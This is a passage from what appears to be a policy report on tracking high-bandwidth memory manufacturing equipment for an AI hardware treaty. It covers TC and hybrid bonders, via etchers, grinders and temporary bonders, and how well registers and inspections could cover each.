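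Hanmi sometimes voluntarily discloses orders worth less than 5 percent of its annual sales. In October 2026 it announced a sale of cutting and inspection machines to Samsung Electro-Mechanics worth 4.24 percent of annual sales, according to *한미반도체, 삼성전기서 245억 장비 수주…첫 대형 발주* (권, 2026). An analyst therefore cannot assume that all orders below 5 percent go undisclosed, or that a month without disclosures had no sales.

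Samsung's purchases are the largest gap in these disclosures. It buys bonders from its own subsidiary, SEMES, which isn't listed on the exchange and so doesn't have to report individual orders under this rule. TrendForce reported in 2024 that Samsung had also bought from the Japanese firms Toray and Shinkawa (now part of Yamaha Robotics). Hanmi's filings cover none of these machines, so an analyst relying on those filings would see part of SK hynix's capacity and almost none of Samsung's.

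Micron's purchases are known mainly through press reports. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) cites a report of about 50 machines, compared with dozens in all of 2024. Micron uses the film process, for which the machines may cost more, so dividing the value of a Micron contract by the price of SK hynix's bonders would not give a reliable machine count. The article also mentions rising orders from Chinese memory makers, which were then expanding production of HBM2, an older generation, but it does not name the buyers or give the number of machines.

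Toolmakers' stock-exchange filings also record only the first sale of a bonder. They don't show whether the memory maker later sells it, moves it abroad or lends it to a contractor. They also omit upgrades, such as faster heads or new software, unless the upgrade contract is large enough to disclose. An analyst relying on these filings could therefore list resold machines in the wrong country and underestimate what upgraded machines can do.

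A treaty could close most of these gaps by requiring toolmakers to report every machine's serial number, model, number of heads, buyer and destination. South Korea would matter most, because the Korean companies Hanmi and SEMES together had 84 percent of HBM bonder revenue in the TechInsights figures, and Hanwha is Korean too. Reports from companies in Singapore and Japan would cover most of the rest. Existing machines would be harder to include, because memory makers would have to declare them and inspectors would have to check the declarations against old sales records.

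### The five tests applied to bonders

Thermocompression (TC) bonders are close to necessary for HBM4, because all three makers use them to stack it. A less specialised chip-placing tool, followed by an oven, might manage shorter stacks of thicker dies, probably with more failures. TC bonders should also remain in use for some years. Hanmi has developed a wider model for the next two generations, HBM5 and HBM6, although it has postponed the launch from late 2026 to 2027 (Chiang 2026, *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*). Hybrid bonders could eventually replace TC bonders in the tallest stacks. A country that imports or has stockpiled finished stacks needs no stacking bonders to assemble accelerators.

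Thermocompression (TC) bonders are used mostly for AI chips, but separating memory stacking from their other work is becoming harder. In 2026 Hanmi began selling TC bonders for joining processors and memory in packages such as TSMC's CoWoS and Intel's EMIB (조, 2026, *한미반도체, HBM TC본더 넘어 2.5D 패키징 공략 본격화*). It has also reportedly won an order for packaging equipment from Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex in the United States (Li, 2026, *Hanmi Semiconductor reportedly lands first back-end foothold at Terafab*). Negotiators of a treaty on AI hardware would want to cover these machines as well, but counting them as memory-stacking tools would inflate the estimate of HBM capacity. Model names help to tell the two kinds apart, as long as buyers use each machine for the job it was sold for.

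Thermocompression bonders have more suppliers than EUV machines do, but still few enough for a register, though the growing number of suppliers makes one harder to keep. Besides the companies in the TechInsights figures, Pereira and Saroha name Kulicke & Soffa, Shibaura and Toray among those strengthening their position in this kind of equipment.

Thermocompression bonders do worst on whether anyone can track them after sale. Hanmi was advertising the compact size of its machines in 2021, in The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches TC Bonder 2.0CS for Silicon Through-Electrodes*. At about $1.9 million each, a hundred bonders would cost roughly as much as one EUV machine. A government prepared to spend billions on cheating could buy a reserve before an agreement began and hide it in an ordinary clean room.

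Location trackers, serial-number checks and the toolmaker's own staff would help inspectors keep track of declared machines. Hanmi had about 60 engineers stationed at SK hynix before it recalled them in April 2025, and people in such jobs know which machines are running. To learn what a bonder had produced, inspectors would need its operating records and some way to detect tampering. A count of completed bonds would be far more informative than the machine's location, because it would distinguish an idle machine from one that had run all year.

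The time needed to replace a thermocompression bonder depends on whether another established supplier is willing to sell. ASMPT joined SK hynix's HBM supply chain in late 2024, and a year later its machines made up about half of the bonders used for HBM4. Developing a new bonder takes longer. Hanwha started in 2020 and signed its first supply contract with SK hynix in March 2025, after its machine passed SK hynix's quality tests. Hanwha already had useful experience, as SEMI, an industry association, lists a Hanwha wire bonder from 1996 and a flip-chip bonder from 2009. Even so, according to the reports from December 2025, none of its machines were being used for HBM4.

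Five years is therefore a reasonable first estimate for an experienced toolmaker with a demanding customer. A state cut off from foreign bonders might develop its own faster, because it could order its memory makers to accept slower, less reliable machines and could ignore the patents that Hanmi and Hanwha are fighting over. Chinese firms are already developing bonders, so in China's case some of those years may have passed.

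## Hybrid bonders and future memory stacks

Hybrid bonders join silicon without solder. No memory maker yet uses them to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the leading supplier has taken little more than two hundred orders for them. A register of hybrid bonders could therefore begin while few have been sold, whereas a register of thermocompression (TC) bonders would have to account for years of past sales. The value of starting early depends largely on whether and when memory makers will need hybrid bonders.

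### How the joint forms

Solder bumps reach their limit at a spacing of about 10 to 20 micrometres from one connection to the next, according to *Hybrid Bonding at Scale* (2025), a market brief written by the research firm Futurum and published by the American toolmaker Applied Materials. Hybrid bonding works below 10 micrometres, and SemiAnalysis' *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow* describes a path to a few hundred nanometres. The direct copper joints in hybrid bonding also have less electrical resistance than solder bumps, so moving data through them takes less power.

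The plant first coats each surface with an insulating film, etches small holes in it and fills them with copper to make pads. Joining the surfaces then takes five steps:

1. A polishing tool smooths the surface until the insulator varies in height by no more than half a nanometre. It leaves the copper pads about 5 nanometres lower than the insulator.
2. A nitrogen plasma activates the surface, so that it attracts water and will stick to a similar surface. Purified water and high-frequency sound then remove particles without scratching it.
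3. Cameras find marks on both pieces, and the bonder lines them up.
4. The bonder brings the pieces together at room temperature. The insulators stick weakly, while the recessed copper pads still don't touch.
5. An oven heats the joined pieces, a step called annealing. The insulators bond firmly, and the copper expands until the pads meet and fuse.

The recess must be the right depth for the last step to work. Copper expands by about 17 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a pad one micrometre deep grows by nearly 5 nanometres when an oven heats it by 280°C, roughly enough to bring it level with the insulator. If the polishing tool removes too much copper, a fault called dishing, the pads may never meet, and if it removes too little, the copper holds the insulators apart.

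Dirt is an even bigger problem. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a particle one micrometre high, which leaves an unbonded area 10 millimetres across. An HBM die is about that wide, so one particle can ruin a layer and all the good dies already in the stack. Solder joints tolerate small particles better because they leave a filled gap between the dies, where the particles can sit harmlessly.

Cutting, grinding and moving dies all produce particles, so plants generally cut the wafer with lasers or plasma instead of saw blades. The needles used in routine electrical testing mark the copper pads, so the plant may have to polish the wafer again.

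Alignment must be precise because the pads are tiny and solid. Molten solder can pull a slightly misplaced die towards its correct position, but solid copper can't. With pads a micrometre or two wide, a misalignment of half a micrometre would remove much of the contact area.

According to SemiAnalysis, hybrid bonding generally needs a clean room of ISO class 3 or better, which allows at most 1,000 particles of 0.1 micrometres or larger per cubic metre of air. Most contract packaging firms would have to build new rooms to meet this standard. A state might hide TC bonders in an ordinary clean room, but a secret hybrid bonding line would need a facility much more like a chip plant.

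### Bonding whole wafers or single dies

In wafer-to-wafer bonding, a machine joins two whole wafers, and the plant cuts them into dies afterwards. EV Group of Austria dominates this market, and its competitors include SUSS MicroTec of Germany and Tokyo Electron. The wafers spend about 20 minutes pressed together in a vacuum chamber, but each pair can contain hundreds of dies. Alignment errors are below 50 nanometres, and cutting produces dust only after the wafers are bonded.

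Manufacturers have used this method for years in cheap, common products. SemiAnalysis lists image sensors from Sony, OmniVision and Samsung, and flash memory from Kioxia, Western Digital and the Chinese company YMTC.

The main weakness of bonding whole wafers is that the plant can't choose which dies to join. If a plant bonded twelve wafers and 90 percent of the dies on each worked, only 28 percent of the stacks would work, even with perfect bonding. The dies on both wafers must also be the same size. The method best suits small dies with high yields, such as image sensors.

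Die-to-wafer bonding avoids both restrictions. The plant tests and cuts one wafer first, and the bonder places only working dies onto the other wafer. An arm lifts each die from its tape and flips it over, and a second arm takes it by suction and puts it in place. This movement sheds particles, and the bonder has much less time to align each die than it would have to align a whole wafer.

BE Semiconductor Industries (Besi), a Dutch toolmaker, leads the market for die-to-wafer hybrid bonding equipment, and ASMPT is its main established rival. AMD was the first customer to sell a product made with hybrid bonding, a 2022 processor with extra cache memory stacked on top. According to Raaijmakers (2025), in *Besi and ASMPT still far ahead in ever crowdier hybrid-bonding market*, only a handful of high-end devices used the method three years later, including AMD's MI300 accelerator.

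Some products need both die-placing machines and wafer-to-wafer bonders. For AMD's processors with stacked cache, TSMC places dies on two temporary carrier wafers, then bonds one carrier's dies to the other's in a single wafer-to-wafer step. SemiAnalysis counts four placements onto carriers for each finished processor. An inspector who assumed one placement per processor could overestimate by a factor of four how many processors the die-placing machines can support.

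### Orders so far

Besi publishes a running total of the hybrid bonding systems its customers have ordered. The figures below come from Quartr's *BE Semiconductor Industries (BESI) Q3 2024 earnings summary*, a February 2026 results statement (Besi, 2026), and *What Does Besi Do?* (Sean, 2026), which reports the company's October 2026 results.

| Results published | Systems ordered to date | Customers |
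|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | More than 100 | Not given |
| February 2026 | More than 150 | 18 |
| October 2026 | More than 215 | 23 |

Customers ordered about three systems a month between the first two reports and about seven a month between the last two. This increase fits with Besi's statement that hybrid bonding orders in 2026 were already more than double the 2025 total (EconoTimes, *Besi's Third-Quarter Order Value Nearly Doubles as Revenue Outlook Holds*, 2026).

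Fewer machines are in use than have been ordered. Some customers asked Besi to deliver their third-quarter orders in time for production in the first half of 2027. The order total also leaves out ASMPT, which won its first order for an HBM hybrid bonder in 2024, according to TrendForce's *HBM Hybrid Bonder Demand Reportedly Rising in 2H25* (2025). The number of working die-to-wafer hybrid bonders worldwide is probably in the low hundreds.

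Besi's total includes small orders as well as large ones, unlike the stock-exchange filings that reveal some of Hanmi's TC bonder sales. Outsiders can use it to see how quickly customers are ordering, but it doesn't name the buyers, as Hanmi's filings do, or show which countries the machines went to. The third-quarter orders came from makers of processors and memory and from firms working on co-packaged optics, which puts optical links in the same package as a chip.

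Besi also supplies the bonders for Kinex, an integrated production line it developed with Applied Materials. The line combines wet cleaning, plasma activation, removal of trapped gas, bonding and measurement in one enclosed system. An activated surface becomes less able to bond over time, so the system schedules each die to keep the delay short and consistent. According to the Futurum brief, the bonders place dies to within about 100 nanometres, and automated alignment checks take about 10 minutes instead of an hour or two.

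A research laboratory might buy a Kinex line with one or two bonders, while a line for mass production can have six, so a register would have to count bonders rather than lines. In its February statement, Besi described a processor customer with six integrated lines and 30 Besi bonders. That customer accounted for up to a fifth of all the systems Besi had sold.

SK hynix bought an integrated line in 2026. In *Hybrid Bonding Expands from Logic to Memory*, Counterpoint Research describes the company as an early adopter that gains an advantage from the purchase, which it interprets as a move towards high-volume production. Besi is more cautious. In October it reported orders from an unnamed leading memory customer for both hybrid bonders and TC bonders, and said the customer was focusing on developing current and future HBM. The customer has probably not settled on either kind of machine, since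 it is buying both for development.

Samsung's plans are larger. *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line* (Wang, 2026) relays a report in the Korean outlet The Elec that Samsung is preparing a line of about 50 die-to-wafer bonders at its Pyeongtaek site. SK hynix was using roughly that many TC bonders for HBM4 at the end of 2025, so Samsung's line would be far larger than a research line. Samsung intends it for both HBM and processors, so even an exact count of its bonders would not be enough to calculate how much memory they could stack. In July, Samsung had not yet settled the order and was negotiating prices and considering Korean suppliers.

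### Why HBM makers have waited

Samsung and SK hynix both kept solder for HBM4, mainly because the permitted height of a stack changed. The industry had expected to need hybrid bonding by now. In mid-2025, TrendForce relayed a Korean report that Samsung would introduce it with HBM4 as early as 2026 and that SK hynix would probably follow with the next version, HBM4E.

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, limited stack height to 720 micrometres for generations up to HBM3E. The processor and memory share cooling hardware, so their heights have to match closely. To add dies within the limit, makers have to thin each layer. Hybrid bonding helps by almost eliminating the gaps between dies. But JEDEC raised the limit to 775 micrometres for HBM4. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* reports that this left enough room for solder bumps.

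JEDEC's members are now discussing another increase. In March 2026 the proposals ranged from 825 to 900 micrometres, according to TrendForce's *Industry Weigh 825–900 μm HBM Thickness for 20-High Stacks* (2026). By July they extended to 1,000 micrometres, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026). Dividing each limit by the number of memory dies plus the base die gives the average room for one layer and its joint:

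| Stack | Height limit | Average room per layer |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4, 12 memory dies | 775 µm | 60 µm |
| HBM4, 16 memory dies | 775 µm | 46 µm |
| 20 memory dies, current limit | 775 µm | 37 µm |
| 20 memory dies, proposed limit | 900 µm | 43 µm |
| 20 memory dies, highest proposal | 1,000 µm | 48 µm |

At 1,000 micrometres, a stack of twenty dies would have slightly more room per layer than a stack of sixteen has today. SK hynix has shown a sixteen-die HBM4 sample. It plans to use solder for that product and keep hybrid bonding as a backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). If JEDEC adopts the highest proposal, height alone may not force makers to switch to hybrid bonding even for HBM5, the generation after HBM4E.

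Hybrid bonding itself creates some of the pressure for taller stacks. TSMC's SoIC process, which uses hybrid bonding to stack processor dies, makes the processor several tens of micrometres thicker than the current limit, so the memory beside it can be taller too. NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services reportedly plan to use SoIC. Wider use of hybrid bonding in processors could therefore delay its use in memory.

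Customers have also shown less interest in tall stacks than memory makers expected. A memory executive quoted in the July report said that talks about sixteen-die HBM remained limited and that twelve-die stacks would remain the main form of HBM4E. NVIDIA's reported move to eight-die stacks for Rubin Ultra would further reduce the need for tall stacks. Hybrid bonding also carries heat out of a stack better than solder and underfill, but Samsung and SK hynix are testing separate structures for removing heat.

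Chiang, in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, attributes the delay in hybrid bonding for HBM to uneven polishing and to the annealing temperature, which is a particular problem for heat-sensitive DRAM. According to Wccftech's *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack*, SK hynix has verified a twelve-die stack made by hybrid bonding but did not disclose its yield, which determines whether the method is affordable.

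Industry forecasts in July 2026 put the earliest likely use of hybrid bonding in sixteen-die HBM4E, in 2027 at the soonest. Even Samsung, one of the keenest developers, may use it for only part of that generation. Counterpoint Research expects the main shift to hybrid bonding to come with HBM5 and stacks of more than twenty dies. In its brief, Futurum predicted pilot programmes between 2027 and 2029 and thought the method could become standard for high-capacity HBM by the end of the decade.

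Besi is more optimistic. In October it predicted that memory makers would adopt hybrid bonding "in a range of stack heights over the next two years", or by late 2028. According to Kitson (2026), in *Chip company Besi sees order intake rise sharply thanks to strong demand*, Besi's share price fell by almost half from its June peak amid investors' fears that SK hynix and Micron would hesitate. Besi sells the machines, so it has an interest in predicting an early date, and the industry has already missed one round of forecasts. Limited production around 2028 and wider use near 2030 seems a reasonable guess, though a generous new height limit could push both dates back.

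### Whether to start a register now

An early register of hybrid bonders would be easy to set up, because Besi had 23 customers in October 2026 and presumably knows where it delivered each machine. If governments required Besi and ASMPT to report every past and future delivery, the register could cover most of today's die-to-wafer bonders without a search for old machines. Governments otherwise have little information about where these machines are, because US export controls do not name hybrid bonders and so produce no licence records for them.

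Kinex's software tracks individual dies through the line and records how long they wait. Inspectors with access to those records could count completed bonds, as they would also want to do with TC bonders. Standalone hybrid bonders may not keep the same data.

Waiting would make tracking hybrid bonders harder, but probably not impossible. Pereira and Saroha estimate that the die-to-wafer hybrid bonding market was worth about $275 million in 2025 and will grow by 57 percent a year until 2030. If Besi's orders grew at that rate from their 2026 level, its cumulative orders would reach nearly 600 machines by the end of 2028, almost three times the present total. A register could still handle the few hundred additional machines. For comparison, ASML sold more than 400 lithography machines in 2024 alone.

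The growing number of suppliers is a better reason to start early. *Korea's hybrid-bonding push targets Besi* (Raaijmakers, 2026) describes four Korean projects competing to develop hybrid bonders and reduce the country's dependence on Besi. Hanmi is also working on one, although TrendForce reported in 2025 that the company lacked mass-production experience. If a Korean company wins Samsung's order, about 50 machines could enter use without appearing in Besi's total. If Samsung's subsidiary SEMES supplied them, they might not appear in a public filing either.

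More large companies are taking an interest in hybrid bonding too. Applied Materials is raising its stake in Besi to about 20 percent, according to Evertiq's *Applied Materials to increase strategic Investment in Besi* (2026). SemiAnalysis has speculated that ASML might develop a rival bonder, though Besi's chief executive says the two companies are partners and expects ASML to focus on stacking transistors within chips. Governments could agree on a reporting format more easily with two established suppliers than with six or seven, but they would have to extend the requirement to each new supplier.

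Wafer-to-wafer machines are harder to deal with because including them would fill the register with tools that make camera sensors and flash memory, some of them already in China, while leaving them out would create a loophole. In the example where 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work, stacking whole wafers would use about 43 dies for each good twelve-die stack, compared with about 13 if the plant selected working dies first. A commercial manufacturer would reject that waste, but a government determined to make accelerators in secret might accept it if its engineers could bond twelve wafers in succession. Recording these machines separately would keep them visible without treating every sensor plant as a source of AI memory.

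The main objection is that a state can make HBM without hybrid bonders. All HBM4 on sale uses solder, and much of HBM4E probably will too. A state verified to have no hybrid bonders could therefore still produce very large amounts of HBM. The count would be somewhat more informative about processors, because AMD's current accelerators depend on hybrid bonding. But NVIDIA's Rubin is a leading accelerator without stacked compute dies, so a limit on hybrid bonders would restrict processor designs more than the number of processors made.

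Governments would also get some warning before hybrid bonders became essential. JEDEC usually settles important specifications a year to eighteen months before commercial production, according to DIGITIMES. If it set a strict height limit for HBM5, memory makers would probably soon buy many hybrid bonders, but if the limit were near 1,000 micrometres, they could probably wait. In the meantime, toolmakers could report serial numbers, buyers and destinations at little cost. Regular inspections would cost much more, and there is little reason to begin them for HBM until a memory maker commits to using hybrid bonders in production.

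## Through-silicon via etch, wafer thinning and temporary bonding tools

Before a memory maker stacks its dies, it has to make through-silicon vias (TSVs), attach the wafer to a temporary carrier and grind it thin, whether it uses thermocompression (TC) bonders or hybrid bonders. According to SUSS MicroTec's *State-of-the art solutions for AI Chip manufacturing* (2025), plants will still need temporary bonding for HBM3 and later generations, even as production shifts to hybrid bonding. A register of the tools for these steps would therefore stay useful after the shift.

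These steps also distinguish high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from ordinary memory. Applied Materials' *HBM* puts conventional DRAM at about 700 process steps and HBM at about 19 more, ten on the front of the wafer and nine on the back. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe TSV tools as the main bottleneck in converting DRAM lines to HBM. For this reason, the industry now quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity, the number of wafers a maker can fit with vias. The same machines do similar work on many other products, which makes verification difficult.

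### Making the via

The plant covers the wafer with a protective layer that has an opening wherever a via should go. A tool then etches the exposed silicon with a plasma of sulphur hexafluoride. The plasma etches silicon in all directions, so one long etch would produce a wide bowl instead of a narrow hole. To prevent this, the tool stops after a few seconds and uses a second gas to coat the inside of the hole with a polymer. In the next cycle, ions travelling straight down clear the coating from the floor but leave most of it on the walls, so the hole gets deeper without getting much wider.

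This method is called deep reactive ion etching, or the Bosch process. *Process Optimization and Performance Evaluation of TSV Arrays for High Voltage Application* gives the timing for one machine from SPTS, a subsidiary of KLA, as one second to clear the coating and eight seconds to etch the silicon. The vias were for high-voltage devices, in silicon more than 400 micrometres thick.

HBM vias are much shallower, at less than 100 micrometres deep. A via 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep has a depth-to-width ratio of 10 to 1. Applied Materials expects widths to fall to 3 micrometres and below. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026) describes a newer Applied Materials tool that can fill vias narrower than 3 micrometres with ratios above 10 to 1.

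Lasers can also make vias, according to *Research of Vertical via Based on Silicon, Ceramic and Glass*, but they are too slow to be a good substitute here. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 450 HBM4 dies measuring 12.8 by 11 millimetres, the size ServeTheHome reports. At 20,000 vias per die, the wafer needs nine million holes. A laser drilling a hypothetical 1,000 holes a second would take two and a half hours, while a plasma etcher cuts all the holes at once.

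The plant next lines each hole with an insulating oxide, because bare copper would leak current into the silicon. It then adds a metal barrier to stop copper atoms from spreading and a thin seed layer of copper to carry the current for plating. A plating tool uses that current to deposit copper from a liquid until the hole is full. An uneven seed layer can leave empty pockets in the copper. A polishing tool then removes the excess copper from the surface.

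The top die in a stack needs no vias, because nothing sits above it. A stack of twelve memory dies therefore has vias in eleven of them and in the base die.

### Thinning a wafer on a carrier

At this stage the vias end inside a wafer about 775 micrometres thick, and the plant has to remove roughly 95 percent of the silicon to reach them. TrendForce gives a typical HBM die thickness of 30 to 50 micrometres. TweakTown's *SK hynix to change wafer cutting for HBM4 memory* gives 20 to 30 micrometres for SK hynix's HBM4 wafers. An and Zhao write that HBM dies are about one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM, which would be about 31 micrometres if they mean a full-thickness wafer. The trend toward thinner dies may partly reverse, because SK hynix reportedly plans to thicken some of the upper dies to strengthen the stack.

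A temporary bonder glues the wafer face down to a glass or silicon carrier. A grinder then thins the wafer from its exposed back, first with a coarse abrasive wheel and then with a finer one. DISCO's *Tech Briefing 2025* (2025) explains that the coarse wheel works quickly but damages the surface, so the plant may polish the wafer afterwards to remove scratches and strengthen the dies.

Grinding into the copper vias can contaminate the silicon and clog the wheel. Plants can instead stop just short of the vias and expose their tips with another etch. Okamoto Machine Tool Works of Japan has developed a machine that grinds silicon and copper together. According to Japan's science and technology agency (JST, 2024), the machine uses porous wheels that resist clogging and adjusts for variations in wafer thickness, and the plant can remove stray copper from the wafer afterwards.

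After the vias are exposed, the plant adds insulation and metal contacts to the back of the wafer. A debonder then separates the wafer from its carrier, which is risky because little else is supporting the silicon. Older machines pull the two apart mechanically. EV Group (2025) argues that this isn't precise enough for future HBM and offers laser release instead. Ultraviolet light can reach the adhesive through a glass carrier. Infrared light passes through silicon and releases an inorganic layer, so it can replace mechanical release without a change of carrier.

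### What one purchase reveals

Of these tools, etchers are the weakest evidence of AI hardware production, because camera sensor makers also use deep silicon etching. Lam Research makes Syndion etchers for vias, Striker tools for the oxide lining and SABRE 3D tools for the copper. A Lam executive says in Silicon Semiconductor's *High memory bandwidth in the spotlight* that all the major memory makers use them. In a statement carried by 3D InCites, Lam claims the leading share of critical deep silicon etching for both vias and camera sensors, but gives no percentage.

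Engineers developed deep silicon etching more than 30 years ago for microelectromechanical systems (MEMS), the tiny moving parts in devices such as motion sensors, according to *Deep Silicon Etch* (Haynes, 2025). Plants now also use it to make camera sensors and power electronics. Lam Research (2025) says its machines have been used in high-volume production for more than two decades, so a register that started with new sales would miss many machines already installed. Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and SPTS also sell etchers.

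Sales of the lining and plating tools are easier to connect to HBM, at least for the companies that sell them. Applied Materials expected its HBM packaging revenue to exceed $600 million in its 2024 financial year and put its share of spending on this equipment above 50 percent. If both figures describe the same market, memory makers were spending up to about $1.2 billion a year on this equipment, far more than they spent on HBM bonders in 2025. Applied Materials can evidently identify which of its sales are for HBM, but outsiders see only the total.

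Grinders have a dominant supplier, the Japanese company DISCO. Morningstar's *Disco Corp* estimates its share of the grinding and dicing market at 60 to 70 percent. DISCO also publishes an unusually detailed breakdown of what its customers use the machines for. In October to December 2025, according to DISCO's *FY2025 Third Quarter Financial Results* (2026), its grinder shipments divided as follows:

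| Use | Share of grinder shipments |
|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | 68% |
| Other semiconductors, mainly power chips | 15% |
| Making blank wafers | 10% |
| Products other than semiconductors | 6% |
| Optical semiconductors | 1% |

The first row combines HBM with every other kind of memory and processor. Its share has also been erratic, rising from 48 percent to 80 percent between two consecutive quarters in 2025. DISCO attributes the year's growth in this row mainly to generative AI but does not separate AI-related sales from the rest.

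Grinders made up 30 percent of DISCO's shipments that quarter, or about 34 billion yen ($220 million), while the whole market for HBM bonders averaged about $116 million a quarter in the first nine months of 2025. Even if HBM makers bought a substantial share of DISCO's grinders, most of the grinders in a register could be for uses other than HBM.

DISCO's sales by country don't help much in locating HBM production either. TrendForce projected that SK hynix and Samsung would ship almost 80 percent of the world's HBM in 2025, but South Korea provided only 6 to 14 percent of DISCO's sales in each of the seven quarters to December 2025, while China provided 27 to 37 percent. Those sales include saws, grinding wheels and other products, and Korean memory makers may buy more from DISCO's competitors.

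DISCO could probably tell a verifier much more than it tells investors. Its December 2025 briefing opens with a warning that it won't answer questions that might help someone predict a particular customer's production capacity or investment plans. A verifier needs to estimate that capacity, so a treaty would have to override this confidentiality.

Temporary bonders are the most informative of the three tools. In its *Annual Report 2025*, SUSS estimates its share of the temporary bonding and debonding market at about 45 percent and names thinning HBM wafers as the largest use. SUSS said in Semiconductor Packaging News that two of the three HBM makers have adopted its machines. EV Group calls itself the leader in wafer bonding, but that market also includes permanent bonding. Tokyo Electron also makes temporary bonders.

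These machines also have other uses. SUSS sells some for packaging AI processors and some for making power chips from silicon carbide, and EV Group has installed a laser debonder at a Fraunhofer research centre in Dresden. The silicon carbide plants use 200-millimetre wafers, while HBM makers use 300-millimetre ones, so a register that recorded wafer size could be used to exclude many of the power-chip machines.

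### A sensor plant with the same purchases

Any plant where each wafer has to pass through all three steps will buy the three kinds of tool in matching quantities, so buying them that way isn't necessarily much more suspicious than buying a single grinder.

Suppose a company makes motion and pressure sensors on 300-millimetre wafers, with vias so that each sensor can connect from below. It etches the vias, glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds it and releases it. It wants to process 10,000 wafers a month, and its machines run for 600 hours a month, so each step has to handle about 17 wafers an hour. With invented but plausible machine speeds, it would need:

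| Step | Wafers per hour | Equipment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Via etching | 4 per chamber | 5 chambers |
| Temporary bonding | 10 per machine | 2 machines |
| Grinding | 20 per machine | 1 machine |
| Release from the carrier | 10 per machine | 2 machines |

A memory maker processing 10,000 HBM wafers a month at the same speeds would buy the same equipment as the sensor company. If the sensors needed deeper vias that took twice as long to etch, the sensor company would buy nine etching chambers instead of five. Its plant would then have more than enough etching capacity for HBM, even though the company had a legitimate reason to buy the extra chambers.

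An inspector couldn't safely ignore such a plant. If 60 percent of the 450 dies on each wafer ended up in working HBM4 stacks, each wafer would supply 270 dies. At twelve dies with vias per stack, 10,000 wafers a month would be enough for 225,000 stacks, which could supply about 28,000 Rubin accelerators. That is almost 40 percent of the stacks needed for 1,000 racks a month, a rate NVIDIA was reportedly exceeding in late 2026. A sensor company could easily justify buying the short list of equipment needed for these steps.

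Research centres are another source of false alarms. Applied Materials tests processes with customers on a line in Singapore that has nearly 100 tools for making vias and micro-bumps. From its equipment alone, the line would look like the start of an HBM plant.

The rest of the site gives better evidence of whether the tools are used for HBM. HBM requires DRAM wafers and a way to stack the dies, usually with TC bonders, and a sensor plant has no obvious need for either. If a DRAM maker bought all three kinds of tool, sensor production would not be a convincing explanation. The company might be making ordinary stacked DRAM, which Saroha (2026) lists separately from HBM in a breakdown of advanced packaging, but it would then already have much of the equipment and experience needed to move into HBM. Having all three kinds of tool is therefore strong evidence that a company can produce stacked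 memory if it already makes DRAM, but weak evidence in almost all other cases.

A state could weaken even this evidence by dividing the work. Patel and colleagues report that in Huawei's HBM project one Chinese company, XMC, makes the wafers and another, SJSemi, packages them. If the tools were similarly split between two sites, neither site would have the full combination. A verifier would have to compare purchases across companies and track the wafers moving between them.

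Inspectors could use production records to settle many doubtful cases. A plant that claimed to make only thick sensors would find it hard to explain settings for etching holes 3 to 5 micrometres wide and then grinding the wafers to a thickness of about 40 micrometres. According to DISCO's *Development of DFG8561* (2025), the company's newest 300-millimetre grinder can use different settings for each wafer in the same cassette. Inspectors would therefore need the full production history, because an operator could process memory wafers between sensor wafers and a brief visit might catch only the sensors.

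### The five tests for each tool

| Test | Via etchers | Grinders | Temporary bonders and debonders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Yes, in practice | Yes, for tall stacks | Yes, for current HBM |
| Use for AI chips | Unknown; many sensors and power chips | Unknown; nearly every kind of chip | Substantial; HBM is the largest use |
| Suppliers | Several, led by Lam | DISCO has most of the market | SUSS has about 45%; few large rivals |
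| Followed after sale | Location: possible. Use: needs production records | Location: difficult for old machines. Use: needs production records | Location: possible. Use: needs production records |
| Replacement time | Short for China; others vary | Probably moderate | Probably a few years |

Grinders would be the hardest tools to track after sale. DISCO introduced its DFG8560 grinder for wafers up to 300 millimetres in 2000 and still listed it in December 2025, so a register would have to cover machines from the past 25 years. Some DISCO grinders reach the used market, and SemiAnalysis links to a dealer's video of one. Small grinders are also common outside industry. Tel Aviv University's *DISCO DAG810* describes a laboratory machine for wafers up to 200 millimetres, suitable for MEMS, sensors and via work.

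Deliveries of replacement grinding wheels might show whether a machine is in use, because the wheels wear out as they remove silicon. Wheels, blades and similar consumables made up 22 percent of DISCO's shipments in late 2025, and the company attributed record sales partly to customers' heavy use of their machines. Regular wheel deliveries to a plant that claimed its grinders were idle would be a reason to inspect it, but they wouldn't show which kind of wafer the plant was grinding.

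Temporary bonders have fewer uses and fewer likely owners. SUSS earns a growing part of its revenue from servicing installed machines, so its records should cover many of them. However, it closed its used-machine business in July 2025, and resales through independent dealers may be harder for it to track.

Replacement times vary more than the table shows. US export rules specifically cover via etchers, but these are the easiest tools for China to replace because Chinese firms already sell them. Zakaria concludes that making vias won't hold back CXMT, China's leading memory maker. Okamoto's grinder is evidence that an established toolmaker can develop a specialised alternative, in its case with help from a national research institute. A buyer cut off only from DISCO could also turn to Tokyo Seimitsu, DISCO's main Japanese competitor. Quartr's *Tokyo Seimitsu (7729) Q2 2026 earnings summary*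 reports that the company expected strong demand for its high-end chip equipment, especially in China.

The closest precedent for a newcomer to temporary bonders is SUSS's return to permanent bonding. SUSS left that market in the 2010s, came back a few years ago and says it quickly caught up technically. A newcomer would probably need longer, because SUSS already had engineers who knew how to align and join wafers. A newcomer would also have to find or develop adhesives and release layers that survive processing and then come off cleanly.

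If negotiators could track only one of the three types of tool, temporary bonders for 300-millimetre wafers would be the best choice. SUSS, EV Group and Tokyo Electron could report their deliveries with relatively little effort, and a delivery to a DRAM maker would be worth investigating. For etchers and grinders, requiring declarations from DRAM makers and the contractors that process their wafers would make more sense than registering every machine in the world.

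## Silicon interposers and the capacity of CoWoS-type packaging lines

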